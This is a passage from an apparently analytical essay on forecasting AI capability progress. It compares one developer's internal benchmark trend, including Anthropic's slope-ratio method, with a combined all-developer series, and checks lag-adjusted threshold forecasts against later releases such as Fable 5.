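| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | none |

Anthropic was 84 days behind with Opus 4.8. It took the lead 12 days later, so a forecast that it would stay about three months behind would soon have been wrong.

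### The case for following one developer

A developer can test all of its own models, including those it never releases, on the same benchmarks with the same scaffold. Its series then has fewer changes in test conditions and fewer missing scores than a public one.

Anthropic has published a trend of this kind, based on its own version of the ECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party summary, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes fitting one line to the scores before a chosen earlier model and another to the scores after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, and a ratio above 1 suggests that progress has sped up. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain. This weakens the test because the newest model strongly influences the later slope.

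The choice of the dividing model matters a great deal in a short series. Anthropic's internal scores are not comparable with Epoch's, but the same calculation on its public record models up to Fable 5, with the dividing model counted in both lines, gives these ratios:

| Dividing model | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5.9 | 18.8 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.6 | 18.5 | 1.7 |
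| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7 | 17.4 | 1.3 |

All three ratios are above 1, so the direction of the change is fairly clear, but its size is not. Much of the change is also companies catching up to the frontier. For all developers together, splitting the reasoning records at GPT-5 Pro gives a ratio of only 1.4. A high ratio at one company may matter for that company's safety planning, but it does not show that the frontier has accelerated by the same factor.

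It is also hard to test models consistently over many years, even when they come from one company. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 and found almost no benchmark that suited all three, because most tests on which GPT-3 got a meaningful score were too easy for GPT-5. On three benchmarks, Epoch could not get results for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. It used a June 2023 version for two and GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 for the third, so the measured gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is probably too small.

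METR's time horizons do cover all three models. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. By the release dates in Epoch's data, the horizon doubled every 197 days between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and every 189 days between GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI's main versions suggest steady growth over five years, but they don't show when the growth happened between releases. OpenAI's o3 had reached 91 minutes by April 2025, so about 4.1 of the 4.7 doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 came before GPT-5.

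A developer's internal series is the best guide to what that developer has already built. It is less useful for predicting when any company will cross a threshold, because it leaves out most of the competitors, and measuring one company more accurately does not make up for the missing data.

The combined series can also help predict a single company's progress. The forecaster extends the line for all developers to the threshold, then adds the company's typical lag. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's median lag was 109 days, which moves the forecast for reaching 160 points from 21 May to 7 September. Anthropic passed 160 on 9 June, so this forecast was 90 days late, while the line through Anthropic's own records was 186 days late. Google DeepMind's median lag was 25 days, so the same method gives 15 June, while the line through its own records gives 18 March. Both dates were too early, but the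 forecast from the combined series was three months closer.

The method did not help with Fable 5.2, which scored 174. The line for all developers predicted 167.9 for a record model released that day, and adding any lag would have lowered the forecast further. A line through Anthropic's own records in the September table predicted even less, 165.8.
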